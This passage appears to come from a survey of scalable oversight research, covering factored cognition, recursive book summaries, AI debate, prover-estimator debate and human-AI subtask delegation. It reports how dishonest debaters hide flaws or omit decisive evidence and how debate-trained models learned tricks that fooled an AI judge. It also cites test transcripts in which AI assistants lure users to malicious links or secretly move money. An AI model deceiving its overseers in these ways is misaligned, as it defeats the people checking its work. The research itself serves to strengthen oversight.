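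Ought's experiments didn't refute factored cognition, but they don't support it much either, and the prospect of larger trees in the future isn't evidence that it works. The objection seems strongest for work such as investigations and debugging, where nobody knows beforehand which facts will matter. It is weak for problems like the table of 64 numbers, where the rule for splitting the question guarantees that no connection gets lost. Most of the problems for which people want AI oversight probably fall in between.

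### From isolated people to visible steps

After the 2020 study, Ought switched from working with isolated people to working with language models. *Ought*, a forum's index of posts by and about the organisation, has a December 2020 entry on a research assistant based on GPT-3. Its April 2022 entries include one on a research assistant called Elicit and a post arguing that people should supervise an AI's process instead of its outcomes.

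Ought's September 2022 tutorial *Factored Cognition* distinguishes between supervising an AI's outcomes, which means judging only its final answer, and supervising its process, which means also judging the reasoning steps that led to that answer. Ought wrote programs it called recipes, which tell a language model how to break down a task. A recipe for answering a question from a research paper might have the model find the relevant paragraphs, extract a fact from each and combine the facts. A person can look at the model's output at every stage.

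In iterated amplification, the tree only produces training data, and the finished AI may reach its answers in an entirely different way. With a recipe, the system still uses the steps when it answers a question, so a person can inspect them each time. That person doesn't have to be isolated and can read one step closely, then open the others, as the reviewers of the arcade game did with related files.

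Checking each step separately would still not be enough. In the argument about the banned film, a judge could have correctly accepted every subclaim and still missed the mistake, which was in the inference from the subclaims to the conclusion. A supervisor has to check that inference too, and needs the original paper to check whether the model left out a paragraph that would have changed the answer.

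The written steps are also useful only if they led to the answer. A recipe can help ensure this by giving the worker at the last stage only what the earlier workers wrote down. But then the last worker can't notice anything the earlier ones left out.

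## Judging a text one has not read: book summaries and debate

A supervisor with time to open the original paper can find out whether a recipe's early steps left something out. People may not have time to read a long novel or thousands of pages of evidence. In two methods of scalable oversight, people judge an AI's work on a text they haven't read. One method builds a book summary from small summaries that people can check. In the other, two AIs argue about the text in front of a judge.

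### Summarising a book from the bottom up

In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), Wu, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-3 to summarise novels. A program cut each book into about 200 passages of roughly 450 words, and the model summarised each passage in 100 words or fewer. The program then joined these summaries in groups of 10 to 13, and the model summarised each group. Two more rounds usually left a single summary of at most about 300 words. This is a form of iterated amplification that splits the task by a fixed rule.

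People trained the model by writing summaries themselves and by choosing the better of two it had written. Reading a passage and comparing two summaries of it took about four minutes, while reading a whole book and summarising it took more than 13 hours. The raters judged each summary only against the text it summarised. Above the lowest level, that text was the model's own earlier summaries, so raters there saw none of the book itself.

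For the final test, two people read each of 40 popular books from 2020, which were too recent for GPT-3 to have seen, and scored the summaries from 1 to 7. A little over 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6, and a little over 15% scored 5. Some summaries written by people got the same scores, but the model's were much worse on average. Whole-book summaries also scored significantly lower than summaries at any single step, so steps that looked acceptable to people who saw only that step still produced summaries that readers of the book found poor.

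Accumulated small mistakes explain part of that gap, and missing context explains another part. In a passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks the heroine for her hand. The rest of the chapter shows that he wants a dance, but the model was given only the passage and wrote that he asked for "her hand in marriage". A rater comparing this summary with the passage would have had little reason to object. The summary would then have become part of the text that raters at the next level up treated as correct.

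Readers of the whole books noticed related errors. The model sometimes picked a quote that misrepresented a character, for example when the character was pretending to be someone else. It also often attributed actions to the wrong person. Wu and colleagues think joining summaries together probably made this worse.

### A clue that no step had a reason to keep

Wu and colleagues also worried about details that matter only later, as in mystery novels. Suppose that in chapter 2 of an invented mystery, the housekeeper sets the hall clock ten minutes fast so that her employer won't miss his train. The rest of the chapter is about a quarrel over a will. The model writes two summaries, and only one mentions the clock. The raters' guidelines penalised unimportant details, so a careful rater picks the summary that leaves the clock out.

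In chapter 30, the detective looks at the clock and realises that the nephew's alibi is off by ten minutes. The model has summaries of earlier passages, but they no longer mention the clock, so it can report that the alibi collapsed but can only guess why. The finished summary lacks the clue that solves the murder, even though every rater did the job properly.

The same thing happened to the crowd workers who rejected reports about terrorists because the aliases were explained elsewhere. Showing the chapter 2 rater more of the earlier book would not have helped, because the reason to keep the clock came 28 chapters later. Themes can disappear in the same way. If a couple's resentment builds through dozens of small remarks, each remark may be too minor for a chapter summary, even though the resentment is what the book is about.

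One remedy is to summarise the book again with a particular question in mind. Wu and colleagues tried this on 100 questions about books and film scripts. They judged that the ordinary summaries correctly answered 10 of the questions, and that summaries made for the question answered 29. If the question is how the detective broke the alibi, the model is more likely to keep the clock in the summary. But the model has to go through the whole book again for each question, and somebody has to think of the question first.

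Wu and colleagues would have liked to let raters look things up in the book, but GPT-3 could take in only about 1,500 words at a time, and lookups would have made the raters' task harder. Today's models can read a whole novel at once, which removes many of the errors that came from working with fragments. But a person who rates one step now has much less context than the AI.

### Two AIs and a judge

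While Wu and colleagues were training the model, nobody who knew the whole book was available to object to a summary. Debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, is meant to provide an objector. Two equally capable AIs argue for opposing answers to a question, a judge picks the winner, and training rewards the AI that won. The hope is that lying is harder than refuting a lie, so an AI that expects its opponent to expose false claims would do best not to make them.

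Researchers have tested this with hard questions about science-fiction stories of around 5,000 words. Each question has a right answer and a tempting wrong one. *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) reports the first of these experiments. Hired writers argued for one answer or the other and supported it with up to three quotes. Crowd workers then had 90 seconds with the story to choose an answer. They did best with the story and the quotes but no arguments, and worst with the story alone.

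A real debate also includes replies. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) added counter-arguments in a second experiment, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, and gave 16 of their better judges up to five minutes per decision. The judges were right 72% of the time with the arguments and 75% with only the quotes, a difference that could be due to chance.

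These results are narrower than the titles suggest. Both comparison groups had quotes chosen by two opposing writers, and in the first experiment those quotes clearly helped. The experiments show that adding arguments to the quotes did not help people who could also search the story. An opponent might still help someone who can't search it.

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), the judges could not read the story. The debaters, most of them from New York University's debate team, could read all of it. In each turn they could write 750 characters, including up to 250 characters of quotes that the software marked as genuine. The judge could ask questions and decide when to end the debate.

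The comparison was with "consultancy", in which the judge questions a single expert who argues for the wrong answer half the time. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in much the same position. Consultancy is harsher, since a good AI is wrong much less than half the time and usually isn't trying to deceive.

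*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used AI debaters. They wrote 16 versions of each argument, and another model picked the most persuasive one. The 21 human judges also never saw the story.

| Experiment | Who argued | Right answers with debate | Right answers in comparison groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, two turns | Freelance writers | 72% | 75% with quotes only |
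| Michael and colleagues | Skilled human debaters | 84% | 74% with one consultant |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | 78% | 80% with one consultant |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo | 88% | 78% with one consultant, 60% with the question alone |

Michael and colleagues added consultancy partway through their study, and the mix of debaters changed over the months, so the format may not explain all of the ten-point difference between 84% and 74%. Khan and colleagues found a gap of the same size in a more controlled experiment.

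GPT-4 was a poor debater in 2023. It kept repeating quotes, and it lied so unconvincingly that when it argued without an opponent, as a "consultant", judges were right more often when it defended the wrong answer (87%) than when it defended the right one (74%). Khan and colleagues found that making debaters more persuasive helped an AI judge get more answers right, while making consultants more persuasive led it to get fewer right. If this holds for people and for stronger models, approving one AI's work without an opponent will become riskier as AI gets better at arguing.

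### How an opponent can stand in for the text

Who chose the text mattered more than how much of it judges saw. Judges in the human debates saw an average of only 3.5% of the story, yet they were right 84% of the time. Michael and colleagues estimate that even a perfect judge would have been right about 92.5% of the time, because some questions were ambiguous. Judges with a human consultant saw more of the story, 5.8%, but were right less often.

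A dishonest consultant can leave out the passage that would settle the question. This happened in 52% of the consultancies that judges got wrong (about 13 of 25). A judge who doesn't know the passage exists is unlikely to ask for it, but in a debate, an opponent who has read the story can win by quoting it.

In one story used by Parrish and colleagues, an alien ship has captured some people, and the question is what the ship most wants. The wrong answer is that it wants to deliver them unharmed to bounty hunters. The writer defending this answer quoted the ship saying that its masters would be displeased if the passengers arrived damaged, which would make sense if the masters were bounty hunters. The opposing writer quoted the ship saying that its masters "merely wish to question and examine you". A judge who read only the first quote could easily be misled, but the second quote corrects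 the impression in one sentence.

The opposing writer also said that the story never mentions bounty hunters. No quote can prove that something is absent from a text, but the other side had a strong reason to quote any mention of them, so its failure to do so is good evidence that there is none. A lone consultant's failure to quote one would be much weaker evidence, because nobody is trying to prove the consultant wrong.

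Ought's film-review judges also had help from an opposing participant, who could offer only short quotes. The debaters in the later experiments could explain what a quote meant, point out a gap in an argument and offer another passage in the next round.

The judge has to be able to trust the quotes. Khan and colleagues expect that without software to verify the quotes, a dishonest debater would invent a rival version of the story, and the judge would be unable to tell which was real. Outside fiction, this means debaters need evidence the judge can check, such as published data or a test that anyone can run.

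The honest debater also has to find the right passage. In 46% of the debates that judges got wrong, or about 11 of 24, the honest debater had missed important evidence. Weak arguments from the honest side were also the most common cause of error in the study by Khan and colleagues. More capable debaters should miss evidence less often, though they will also be better at defending the wrong answer.

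Training against an opponent can help judges even when the opponent doesn't reply. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, a 2024 study, compared models trained to win debates with models trained as consultants. In both cases, the judges read one argument from each side and no rebuttals. They were more accurate with the debate-trained models. Perhaps models that train against an opponent learn to leave out claims that an opponent could attack.

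### Flaws that neither side can find

Judges in the story experiments read the whole exchange, but in the original proposal they have much less to do. In each round the debaters pick one disputed claim and argue only about that, until the dispute is small enough for a person to settle. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an AI that has written a large code change. A second AI claims that one function returns the wrong value. The argument narrows to one step of that function, then to a library the step relies on, and finally to which version of the library is installed, which a person can check without understanding the code.

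This leaves the person a tiny task, like the robotaxi worker's yes-or-no question. But here an opponent looking for faults has helped choose the task, and that opponent may find an error in something the first AI was sure about.

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reported a serious problem with this approach. When people debated physics questions in front of human judges, a dishonest debater could often build an argument that both debaters knew was wrong somewhere, but neither could find the mistake.

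A simplified version of one of their examples uses prime numbers. A quick test can show that a very large number isn't prime without revealing its factors, and finding the factors may take far too long. A dishonest debater who says the number is prime can divide the possible values of its smallest factor into four ranges and claim that none of them contains it. The honest debater knows that exactly one of the four claims is false but has to guess which. The dishonest debater then divides the chosen range into four again. An honest debater who has to guess correctly ten times in a row will succeed about once in a million tries.

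Barnes and Christiano don't think this trick would fool a judge, because the honest debater could explain why factors are so hard to find. They were more worried about a general method in which the dishonest debater picks a subclaim that is almost certainly true if the answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if the answer is wrong. The debater then argues that the subclaim is true and that it implies the answer, and defends each of those two steps in the same way. In their formal logic version, ten rounds produce 1,024 steps, exactly one of which is false. A judge who checks 50 of them at random has about a 5% chance of finding it.

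Rejecting all long arguments would not solve the problem, because honest arguments can be long too. Barnes and Christiano give an honest physics argument with about 30 steps, although they had written out less than half of it. Among the steps they had fully worked out, the largest disagreement was over whether a step was certain or 96% likely. A dishonest opponent can say that an honest argument has a mistake somewhere, and an honest opponent has to say the same about a dishonest one. Checking individual steps may not help the judge tell them apart, because almost every step in the dishonest argument will also be right.

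Giving the judge more context would not help here, because the honest debater can read everything and still can't find the flaw. An opponent can make up for a text the judge hasn't read only by finding the passage that matters, which is feasible in a 5,000-word story but may not be in an argument with a thousand steps.

Barnes and Christiano had more success addressing another weakness. In the film-review study, judges accepted an argument whose subclaims were all true but didn't support its conclusion. Under the revised debate rules, each round includes the question of which answer the subclaims favour, so the honest debater can choose to argue about a misleading implication even when every separate claim is true.

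### Betting on where the mistake is

One theoretical response is to make the debaters write out the entire argument in steps a person could judge. An honest debater can then win without an impossible amount of computation. But Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that an AI defending a code change would have to document how and why every piece of the code works, which would use up much of the time debate was supposed to save.

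Their own protocol, prover-estimator debate, still narrows the debate but changes the opponent's task. One AI, the prover, breaks its argument into subclaims. The other, the estimator, says how likely each subclaim is to be true, without having to find the false one. The prover then picks a subclaim and bets that the estimate is too high or too low. It gains if it is right and loses if it is wrong, and more is at stake the larger the estimator's error. The debate continues on that subclaim, and in the last round a person's judgement settles the bet.

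In the prime-number example, the estimator can say that the number isn't prime and that each of the four claims is 75% likely to be true, which is consistent because exactly one of them is false. The prover doesn't know where the factor is either, so it can't expect to gain by betting for or against any of the claims. Hiding a mistake from the opponent therefore no longer helps the prover if it can't find the mistake itself.

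Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that an honest estimator can do well on average against a dishonest prover without vastly more computing power. But an honest prover can win only if its argument is stable, meaning that small doubts about the subclaims don't add up to a large doubt about the conclusion. Suppose two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works. Even if nearly a sixth of all the studies were worthless, most of the evidence would still favour the drug. An argument with 1,000 steps that must all be right is much less stable.

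If the only arguments an honest prover can find are fragile, it loses even though it is right. This errs on the side of safety, but some true and useful answers would fail. The honest prover must also know the answer to every subclaim that could come up, which rules out conclusions that an AI has reached by a kind of trained intuition and can't break down into steps it is sure of. Each round can have only a few subclaims, because in the general proof every extra one multiplies the estimator's work by about eight.

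The main theorem in an early version of the paper had an error that came from the definition of stability. Three of the six authors found and fixed it, and the July 2026 version contains the corrected proof.

The theorem treats the person's final judgement as correct. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* instead assumes that people will sometimes carry out a check badly. Its guarantees depend on how often that happens and on how often a properly done check lets a false claim through. Anyone using these guarantees has to measure both rates for their particular job. The doctors missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts, which suggests that the first rate can be high.

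### Tests with people in 2025 and 2026

Judges in the story experiments had no opinion about the answer beforehand. People have opinions about many real questions, and *Confirmation bias* (2025) warns that they may also defer too readily to an AI they think knows more than they do. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested debate on claims about COVID-19 with judges who already held views on the subject. After a debate, people judged 70.1% of claims correctly, while language models playing people with particular backgrounds and beliefs got 78.5% right.

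A larger experiment used much stronger debaters. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated little-known scientific and technical subjects, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. The experiment used no hidden text and no quote-checking software. About half of the 507 participants began with a false belief about the general subject, for example that supersonic aircraft had never existed. Each person answered a question, read one debate or consultancy, and answered again.

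| | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals who read a debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Individuals who read a consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Groups that voted after reading a debate | 43.1% | 62.5% |

The improvements after debate were statistically significant, but they are weaker evidence for debate than they seem. Judges who read a debate started below 50%, so their accuracy would have risen even if the debate had only confused them into guessing. The percentages imply that about 92 people were in this group, too few to be confident that 57.6% is better than chance. The consultancy group started ten points higher, so it had less room to improve.

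Voting helped more than discussion. In the groups that talked after reading a debate, 63.0% of people were right before the discussion and 62.2% after it. The judges' confidence was also informative. Judgements made with at least 85% confidence after the debate were right 75% of the time, but only 28% of judgements were that confident. A system could accept those answers and send the rest for a closer look, but it would need to allow for the quarter of confident answers that were wrong.

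The story debates were easy to judge mainly because both debaters could quote a fixed text that neither could alter. The new experiment had no such text, so its results don't show that debate has become less useful since the 88% that Khan and colleagues reported. Carro and colleagues cite earlier work in which debate did not consistently beat letting judges answer directly when debaters had no extra information. This fits the idea that an opponent helps mainly by supplying evidence the judge lacks.

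AI debaters have improved a great deal. In 2023, GPT-4 couldn't produce debates more helpful than a consultancy, and by 2026 an AI could change people's minds about subjects they had misunderstood. Better debaters should be better at finding the passage that exposes a lie, but they may also be better at exploiting a judge's weaknesses. Carro and colleagues mention a 2026 experiment in which training through debate made models more accurate at mathematics, but the debaters also learned tricks that worked on the AI judge.

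A wider gap in ability may weaken oversight even without such tricks. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes a comparison of four oversight games, including debate and a search for hidden faults in code. Debate had the highest success rate for a given gap in ability between overseer and AI, but success rates fell in all four games as the AI grew stronger.

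## Experiments that hand people the subtasks an AI is unsure of

In a debate, an opponent looking for mistakes helps decide what the person judges. Many systems instead give people the subtasks the AI is unsure of, and several research teams have measured how many of the AI's mistakes people correct this way.

### What to tell someone who receives a doubtful case

In an early experiment, reported in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) asked what people should know when they receive a picture that an AI is unsure of. The pictures came from camera traps in the Serengeti, which take a photograph when something moves nearby. About seven in ten contain no animal. An AI can sort most of the pictures, and if people looked only at the doubtful 1%, their work would fall from about 300 hours a month to about three.

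Each of their 198 participants judged 80 such pictures. Some pictures came with a note that the AI had passed them on, some with the AI's guess, some with both and some with neither. The researchers chose the pictures so that the AI's guess was right for exactly half of them.

People did best when they saw only the note, getting 61.9% right, compared with 58.4% when they saw neither message. Bondi and colleagues think people may have concentrated harder when they knew a picture was difficult, though the study did not measure how long people looked. The AI's guess made people less accurate on average. When it was wrong and came without the note, people were right only 41.9% of the time, compared with about 51% for the same kind of picture in the other conditions. A correct guess helped less than a wrong one hurt, because people already tended to agree with the AI where it was right.

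This harm depends partly on the even split between right and wrong guesses. In the full collection, the AI guessed correctly on about 58% of the pictures it was unsure of. With that mix, seeing only the AI's guess would have lowered people's accuracy by less than a percentage point. Bondi and colleagues don't expect the same pattern for other tasks or for experts.

In medicine, telling people that the AI had deferred a decision to them had a worse effect. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, gave 259 hospital clinicians written cases of patients struggling to breathe. A patient could have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease, or any combination of these, and each condition needed its own treatment. Some clinicians saw the AI's ratings for all three conditions, including those it got wrong. For others,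 the AI withheld every wrong rating and a few right ones, and displayed a message that it deferred to the clinician.

| On conditions where the AI was nearly always wrong | Right treatment decisions | Needed treatments missed | Unneeded treatments given |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| AI's ratings shown | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| AI's ratings withheld | 55% | 42% | 41% |

Withholding the ratings stopped the unneeded treatments but not the missed ones. Clinicians may have assumed that a missing rating meant the patient didn't have the condition, even though they had all confirmed in advance that it didn't mean this. The missed treatments can't be explained by missing context or a wrong rating, because clinicians could see the whole case and had no wrong rating to follow. Tiredness may have contributed, though, because every clinician did the cases without AI first.

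### Nine kinds of help for fact-checkers

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, had people and an AI judge whether 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini were accurate. For each sentence, the AI searched the web, quoted evidence and gave a verdict, repeating this up to 50 times. Its confidence was the share of verdicts that matched the most common one. For the 280 sentences where that share was 62% or less, the researchers used the majority verdict of several people instead.

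| Who judged | Right on all 1,918 sentences | Right on the 280 doubtful ones |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 87.7% | 60.5% |
| People alone | 80.6% | 71.3% |
| AI, with people judging the doubtful sentences | 89.3% | 71.3% |
| The same, with people seeing the AI's evidence | 91.3% | 84.5% |

This is complementarity on a realistic task, even though the people were worse than the AI overall. They got about 200 of the 280 doubtful sentences right, compared with about 169 for the AI. Those 30 or so extra right answers account for the rise from 87.7% to 89.3%.

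Jain and colleagues also compared nine kinds of help. People who saw the AI's search results and the quotes it selected, but not its reasoning or verdict, did better than people without help. Their accuracy was 79.3% against 71.3% where the AI's hidden verdict was right, and 64.0% against 61.5% where it was wrong, so the evidence did no harm even then. People who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict reached about 85% where the AI was right, but did significantly worse than unaided people where it was wrong. Showing people two opposing arguments, as in a debate, neither helped nor hurt, perhaps because there was so much to read.

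In a later round, when the participants had more practice, unaided individuals were right 82.7% of the time, up from 75.1%. Showing people evidence no longer improved their accuracy, and showing them the AI's verdict with its confidence reduced it. Practice may also have contributed to the 84.5% in the table, because that session was open to people who had taken part before. The researchers chose the 62% cut-off using the same sentences they tested it on, so it might do less well on new ones.

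Like the radiologists in the Swedish trials, these fact-checkers judged whole cases. Splitting a single case into parts is a harder test.

### Splitting a question into parts

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested a method called subtask delegation. An AI splits a question into subtasks, answers each and states how confident it is. It asks a person about any subtask where its confidence is below 80%, then combines all the answers into one. The AI in the study was GPT-5-mini, a small model well behind today's best. It split each question into 8.86 subtasks on average, and about 20% of these went to people.

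The researchers used the method only on questions where the AI's initial confidence was low. The table shows how many of the 122 test questions each approach got right. "People alone" means the majority answer of three people without AI help. The last column also includes questions from outside the test set.

| Kind of question | Questions | People alone | AI alone | Subtask delegation | Subtasks sent to people |
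|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts that take several web searches | 20 | 9 | 6 | 11 | 48.6% |
| Long stories | 16 | 6 | 10 | 10 | 0.5% |
| Reasoning puzzles | 46 | 13 | 12 | 12 | 23.0% |
| Graduate-level science | 12 | 6 | 4 | 1 | 21.2% |
| Very hard specialist questions | 11 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 32.6% |
| Detecting deception | 17 | 9 | 14 | 0 | about 5% |
| All | 122 | 43 | 46 | 36 | 20.0% |

The samples are so small that the 25-point gain on long stories represents four more right answers, and the 41.7-point loss on science represents five fewer.

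People are very unlikely to have produced the gain on long stories, because they received only about one of the roughly 208 subtasks and the final score was the same as the AI's own. Xu and colleagues attribute the gain to the splitting, which they say focuses attention on the relevant passages. A simpler explanation is that the AI was answering the questions and was better at them than people who had to read a whole story.

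The web-search questions are better evidence for narrow tasks. One of them might ask for a politician who took up a post in the same year as two other events. A person can look up each year without understanding the rest of the question, much as a programmer in Ought's relay could write a test for prime numbers. People received almost half of these subtasks, and the combined answers beat those of either people or the AI working alone.

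The science questions often required someone to weigh several pieces of expert evidence together, such as a molecule's symmetry and its measured spectrum. On some, the AI answered every subtask with at least 90% confidence, asked people nothing and still got the final answer wrong. People working alone scored 50%, but this may overstate their ability because the correct option was always listed first. Participants chose the first option 38% of the time on these questions, compared with 21% on other multiple-choice questions.

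### The question that disappeared

In the deception tasks, participants had to say whether an AI assistant in a transcript was behaving suspiciously. Xu and colleagues report no gain from delegation in their main text, but their detailed results show that correct answers fell from nine out of 17 for people alone to none with delegation.

In one transcript, an AI tutor talks about gardening while trying to get the user to click a malicious link. GPT-5-mini split this into ten subtasks about gardening, such as how to remove weeds and keep cats away. In another transcript, an AI agent secretly moves money to an unauthorised account, and the 14 subtasks were about spreadsheet columns and verifying payments. None of the subtasks in either case was to judge whether the assistant was behaving suspiciously, so a person could have answered all ten gardening questions correctly without helping to catch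 the tutor.

The AI gave a confidence score for each answer but none for how it divided the task. It could be right to be 95% confident in its answer about groundcover plants and still have divided the task into the wrong questions. Sending people only the subtasks the AI is unsure of cannot catch this mistake, because none of the subtasks looks doubtful. In the transcript about the money, the AI sent no subtasks to people.

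Still, a score of zero is strange for a yes-or-no question. Random guessing would get eight or nine of the 17 right on average, and would get all 17 wrong only about once in 131,000 tries. About a third of the transcripts in the full collection were harmless, so even a system that never called anything suspicious should normally have got a few right. Perhaps the combined answers were about gardening or payments and didn't include a yes or no, so a grader would have marked them all wrong. The AI alone got 14 of the 17 right, so it could judge the transcripts when it had the right question. Instructions that always include the original question as a subtask might fix much of this, and Xu and colleagues propose something similar.

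With the deception tasks excluded, delegation produced 36 correct answers out of 105, compared with 34 for people alone and 32 for the AI alone. Differences this small could easily be due to chance.

Xu and colleagues give conflicting accounts of what participants saw. When they describe the method and the interface, they say that people saw the AI's proposed answers and could override the confident ones. But when they discuss overreliance, they say that people answered subtasks "without viewing model answers". The first account seems more likely because it is more detailed. The difference matters because people who saw the answers could defer to them, and without that possibility any effect must come from splitting the task.

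The correction rate did not fall in this experiment. On questions the AI got wrong, answers were right 19.3% of the time when people worked alone and 20.5% with delegation. Accuracy fell on questions the AI had got right, from 43.5% to 35.8%, though that drop could be chance. GPT-5-mini assembled the final answers, so these figures measure the whole process and not only what people contributed.

### More right answers and fewer corrections

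*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger experiment, which a team with several of the same members ran in the summer of 2026. They collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 items, including questions about different cultures, conversations in which an AI might be lying, and instructions that a household robot should perhaps refuse. Three people judged each item without help, three with subtask delegation and three with another kind of help. The team used the most common answer from each group of three.

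Shi and colleagues define three quantities that make it possible to measure what people add to an AI:

- Opportunity is the share of all items on which the human answer is right and the AI's is wrong.
- Risk is the share on which the AI is right and the human answer is wrong.
- The ceiling is the accuracy of a perfect chooser, who picks the right answer whenever either side has it. It equals the AI's accuracy plus the opportunity.

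The ceiling equals the AI's accuracy plus the opportunity, and it also equals the human accuracy plus the risk. A perfect chooser therefore beats the more accurate of the two by the smaller of the opportunity and the risk. If people and an AI are both right 65% of the time but fail on the same items, the opportunity and the risk are both zero, and combining the people's answers with the AI's gains nothing.

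Google's Gemini 3 Flash did the splitting. Without help, people were right on 62.5% of items. The opportunity was 13.2%, the risk 14.2% and the ceiling 76.6%, so Gemini was right on about 63.4%. People and Gemini were about equally accurate but made different mistakes, so always choosing the correct answer when either had it would have raised accuracy by 13 to 14 points.

With subtask delegation, human accuracy rose to 64.5%, but the correction rate fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. The published percentages imply roughly these numbers:

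| | Right where Gemini was right (about 2,510 items) | Right where Gemini was wrong (about 1,450 items) | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| People alone | 1,950 (78%) | 524 (36.2%) | 62.5% |
| People with subtask delegation | 2,240 (89%) | 316 (21.8%) | 64.5% |

People gave about 290 more right answers on items Gemini got right, but about 200 fewer on items it got wrong. The share of all items that people got right and Gemini got wrong fell from 13.2% to about 8.0% (21.8% of the 36.6% that Gemini got wrong). Someone who always picked the right answer when either had it would therefore score about 71.4%, down from 76.6%. That person's lead over the better of the two fell from about 13 points to about seven.

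Delegation helped a little if someone needs one answer and will use whatever the assisted person decides, but people with delegation caught two-fifths fewer of the AI's mistakes, which is a bad result if catching them is the person's job. Some of these mistakes could be dangerous. People without help correctly judged 89.7% of detailed unsafe plans for the household robot, compared with 84.9% for people with delegation.

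The correction rate here is measured against the answers Gemini gave when it worked alone, which participants did not always see. For the cultural questions and some factual ones, Gemini could search the web when it answered alone but not when it was helping people. Participants may therefore never have seen some of the counted errors.

### Deference or narrowness?

Much of the time, people had hardly any subtasks to work on, so these results don't clearly show that working on fragments makes people lose sight of the whole and miss the AI's errors. On the cultural questions, which make up almost a third of the items, Gemini had already filled in 96% of the subtasks. In 86.5% of sessions on these questions, nothing was left to answer, so the person just looked over a completed form, much like a doctor with a drafted reply. Shi and colleagues don't report these figures for the other kinds of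 item.

Corrections also fell with the other kind of help, in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 suggested up to three answers to the whole question, each with a short reason, in random order and with its top choice unmarked. The correction rate, measured against Sonnet's answers, fell from 36.7% to 20.6%, slightly more than with delegation. When Sonnet's top choice was wrong but another of its suggestions was right, people who picked a suggestion picked the right one only 11% of the time on items about deception and 16% of the time when judging which of two replies a user had preferred. So corrections can fall sharply even when nobody splits the question, but this doesn't show that splitting is harmless, particularly as the two kinds of help used different models.

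The participants probably didn't lack much context either. Xu and colleagues' interface showed the subtasks next to the full question, and Shi and colleagues describe presenting items the same way in all conditions. Both experiments limited what people were asked to do more than what they could see.

A few items show how this can go wrong, though Shi and colleagues picked them because the help had a large effect. In one, a user asks whether music can have bad effects, and the rater has to judge which of two replies the user preferred. One reply ends by asking whether the effects resemble those in a film the user watched. The user had presumably mentioned the film earlier, but that part of the conversation was missing. Gemini's subtasks were to decide whether the user's message mentioned a film (no), whether the reply contained an irrelevant reference (yes) and which reply was better (the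 other one). All three people with this help chose the other reply, while all three without it correctly chose the one that mentioned the film. Nobody could see the earlier conversation, so missing context doesn't explain the difference between the groups. Gemini had treated the missing context as a fault in the reply, and its subtasks conveyed that judgement to the raters.

In another item, splitting the task did harm. People had to find a Danish film director born exactly 24 years after a certain singer and 60 years after a certain producer. Gemini had the right answer, but the method didn't show it to the three people who were given subtasks. Each of them got a different set, with a different starting fact filled in, such as one producer's birth year, and each arrived at a different wrong director. Of the three people who worked without help, one found the right director, after almost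 ten minutes. The people given subtasks can't have been deferring to a final answer, since they saw none, but they may have trusted the facts that Gemini had filled in.

The comparisons are also observational. Shi and colleagues ran each condition as a separate study over the same month, and their records don't show that people were randomly assigned to conditions, so one group may have included more careful people. On the household-robot items, 11 people provided all the unassisted answers, about 175 each, so one or two unusually good judges could have shifted the result. On the cultural questions, the software at first discarded a quarter of the unassisted answers because people had typed them in an unexpected format. This error produced most of delegation's apparent advantage on those questions until the team corrected it.

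### An experiment that would separate the two

Bondi and colleagues' design, which varied two messages independently, could be adapted to tell deference and narrowness apart. An AI would split a set of questions into subtasks once, and every participant would answer the same subtasks in the same amount of time. Chance would put each participant in one of four groups:

| | AI's answers hidden | AI's answers shown |
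|---|---|---|
| Whole question and all its material visible | Neither cause at work | Deference only |
| Only the subtask visible | Narrowness only | Both |

A fixed program would combine the answers the same way for every group, so that differences in the results came from the people. If seeing only the subtask makes errors harder to catch, people who see only that part will correct fewer errors than people who see the whole task, even when the AI's answers are hidden. If people defer to the AI, those who see its answers will correct fewer errors than those who don't, even when both can see the whole task. The two effects could also reinforce each other, since someone who lacks the material to check an answer has more reason to accept it.

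The questions would need to include some with known errors that span several parts, where seeing only one part should do the most harm. They should also include some that the AI has split badly, as with the gardening transcript, to test whether people who can see the whole notice that the subtasks miss the point. A fifth group should answer the questions without any AI, because Jabbour and colleagues found that clinicians with a silent AI behaved differently from clinicians without one.

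To have a four-in-five chance of detecting a fall in the correction rate from 36% to 29%, this study would need only about 700 independent answers from each group to questions the AI got wrong. Shi and colleagues' collection contains about 1,450 such questions.

### When the AI is confidently wrong

People can correct the AI's errors only in the cases they are sent. Sending a case to a person raises accuracy if the person is right and the AI is wrong, lowers it if the reverse is true, and otherwise changes nothing. To improve accuracy overall, a routing rule therefore has to send people more cases of the first kind than of the second. Choosing cases by low confidence works well if the AI tends to be wrong when its confidence is low and people do better than the AI on those cases. Both were true of the fact-checking task.

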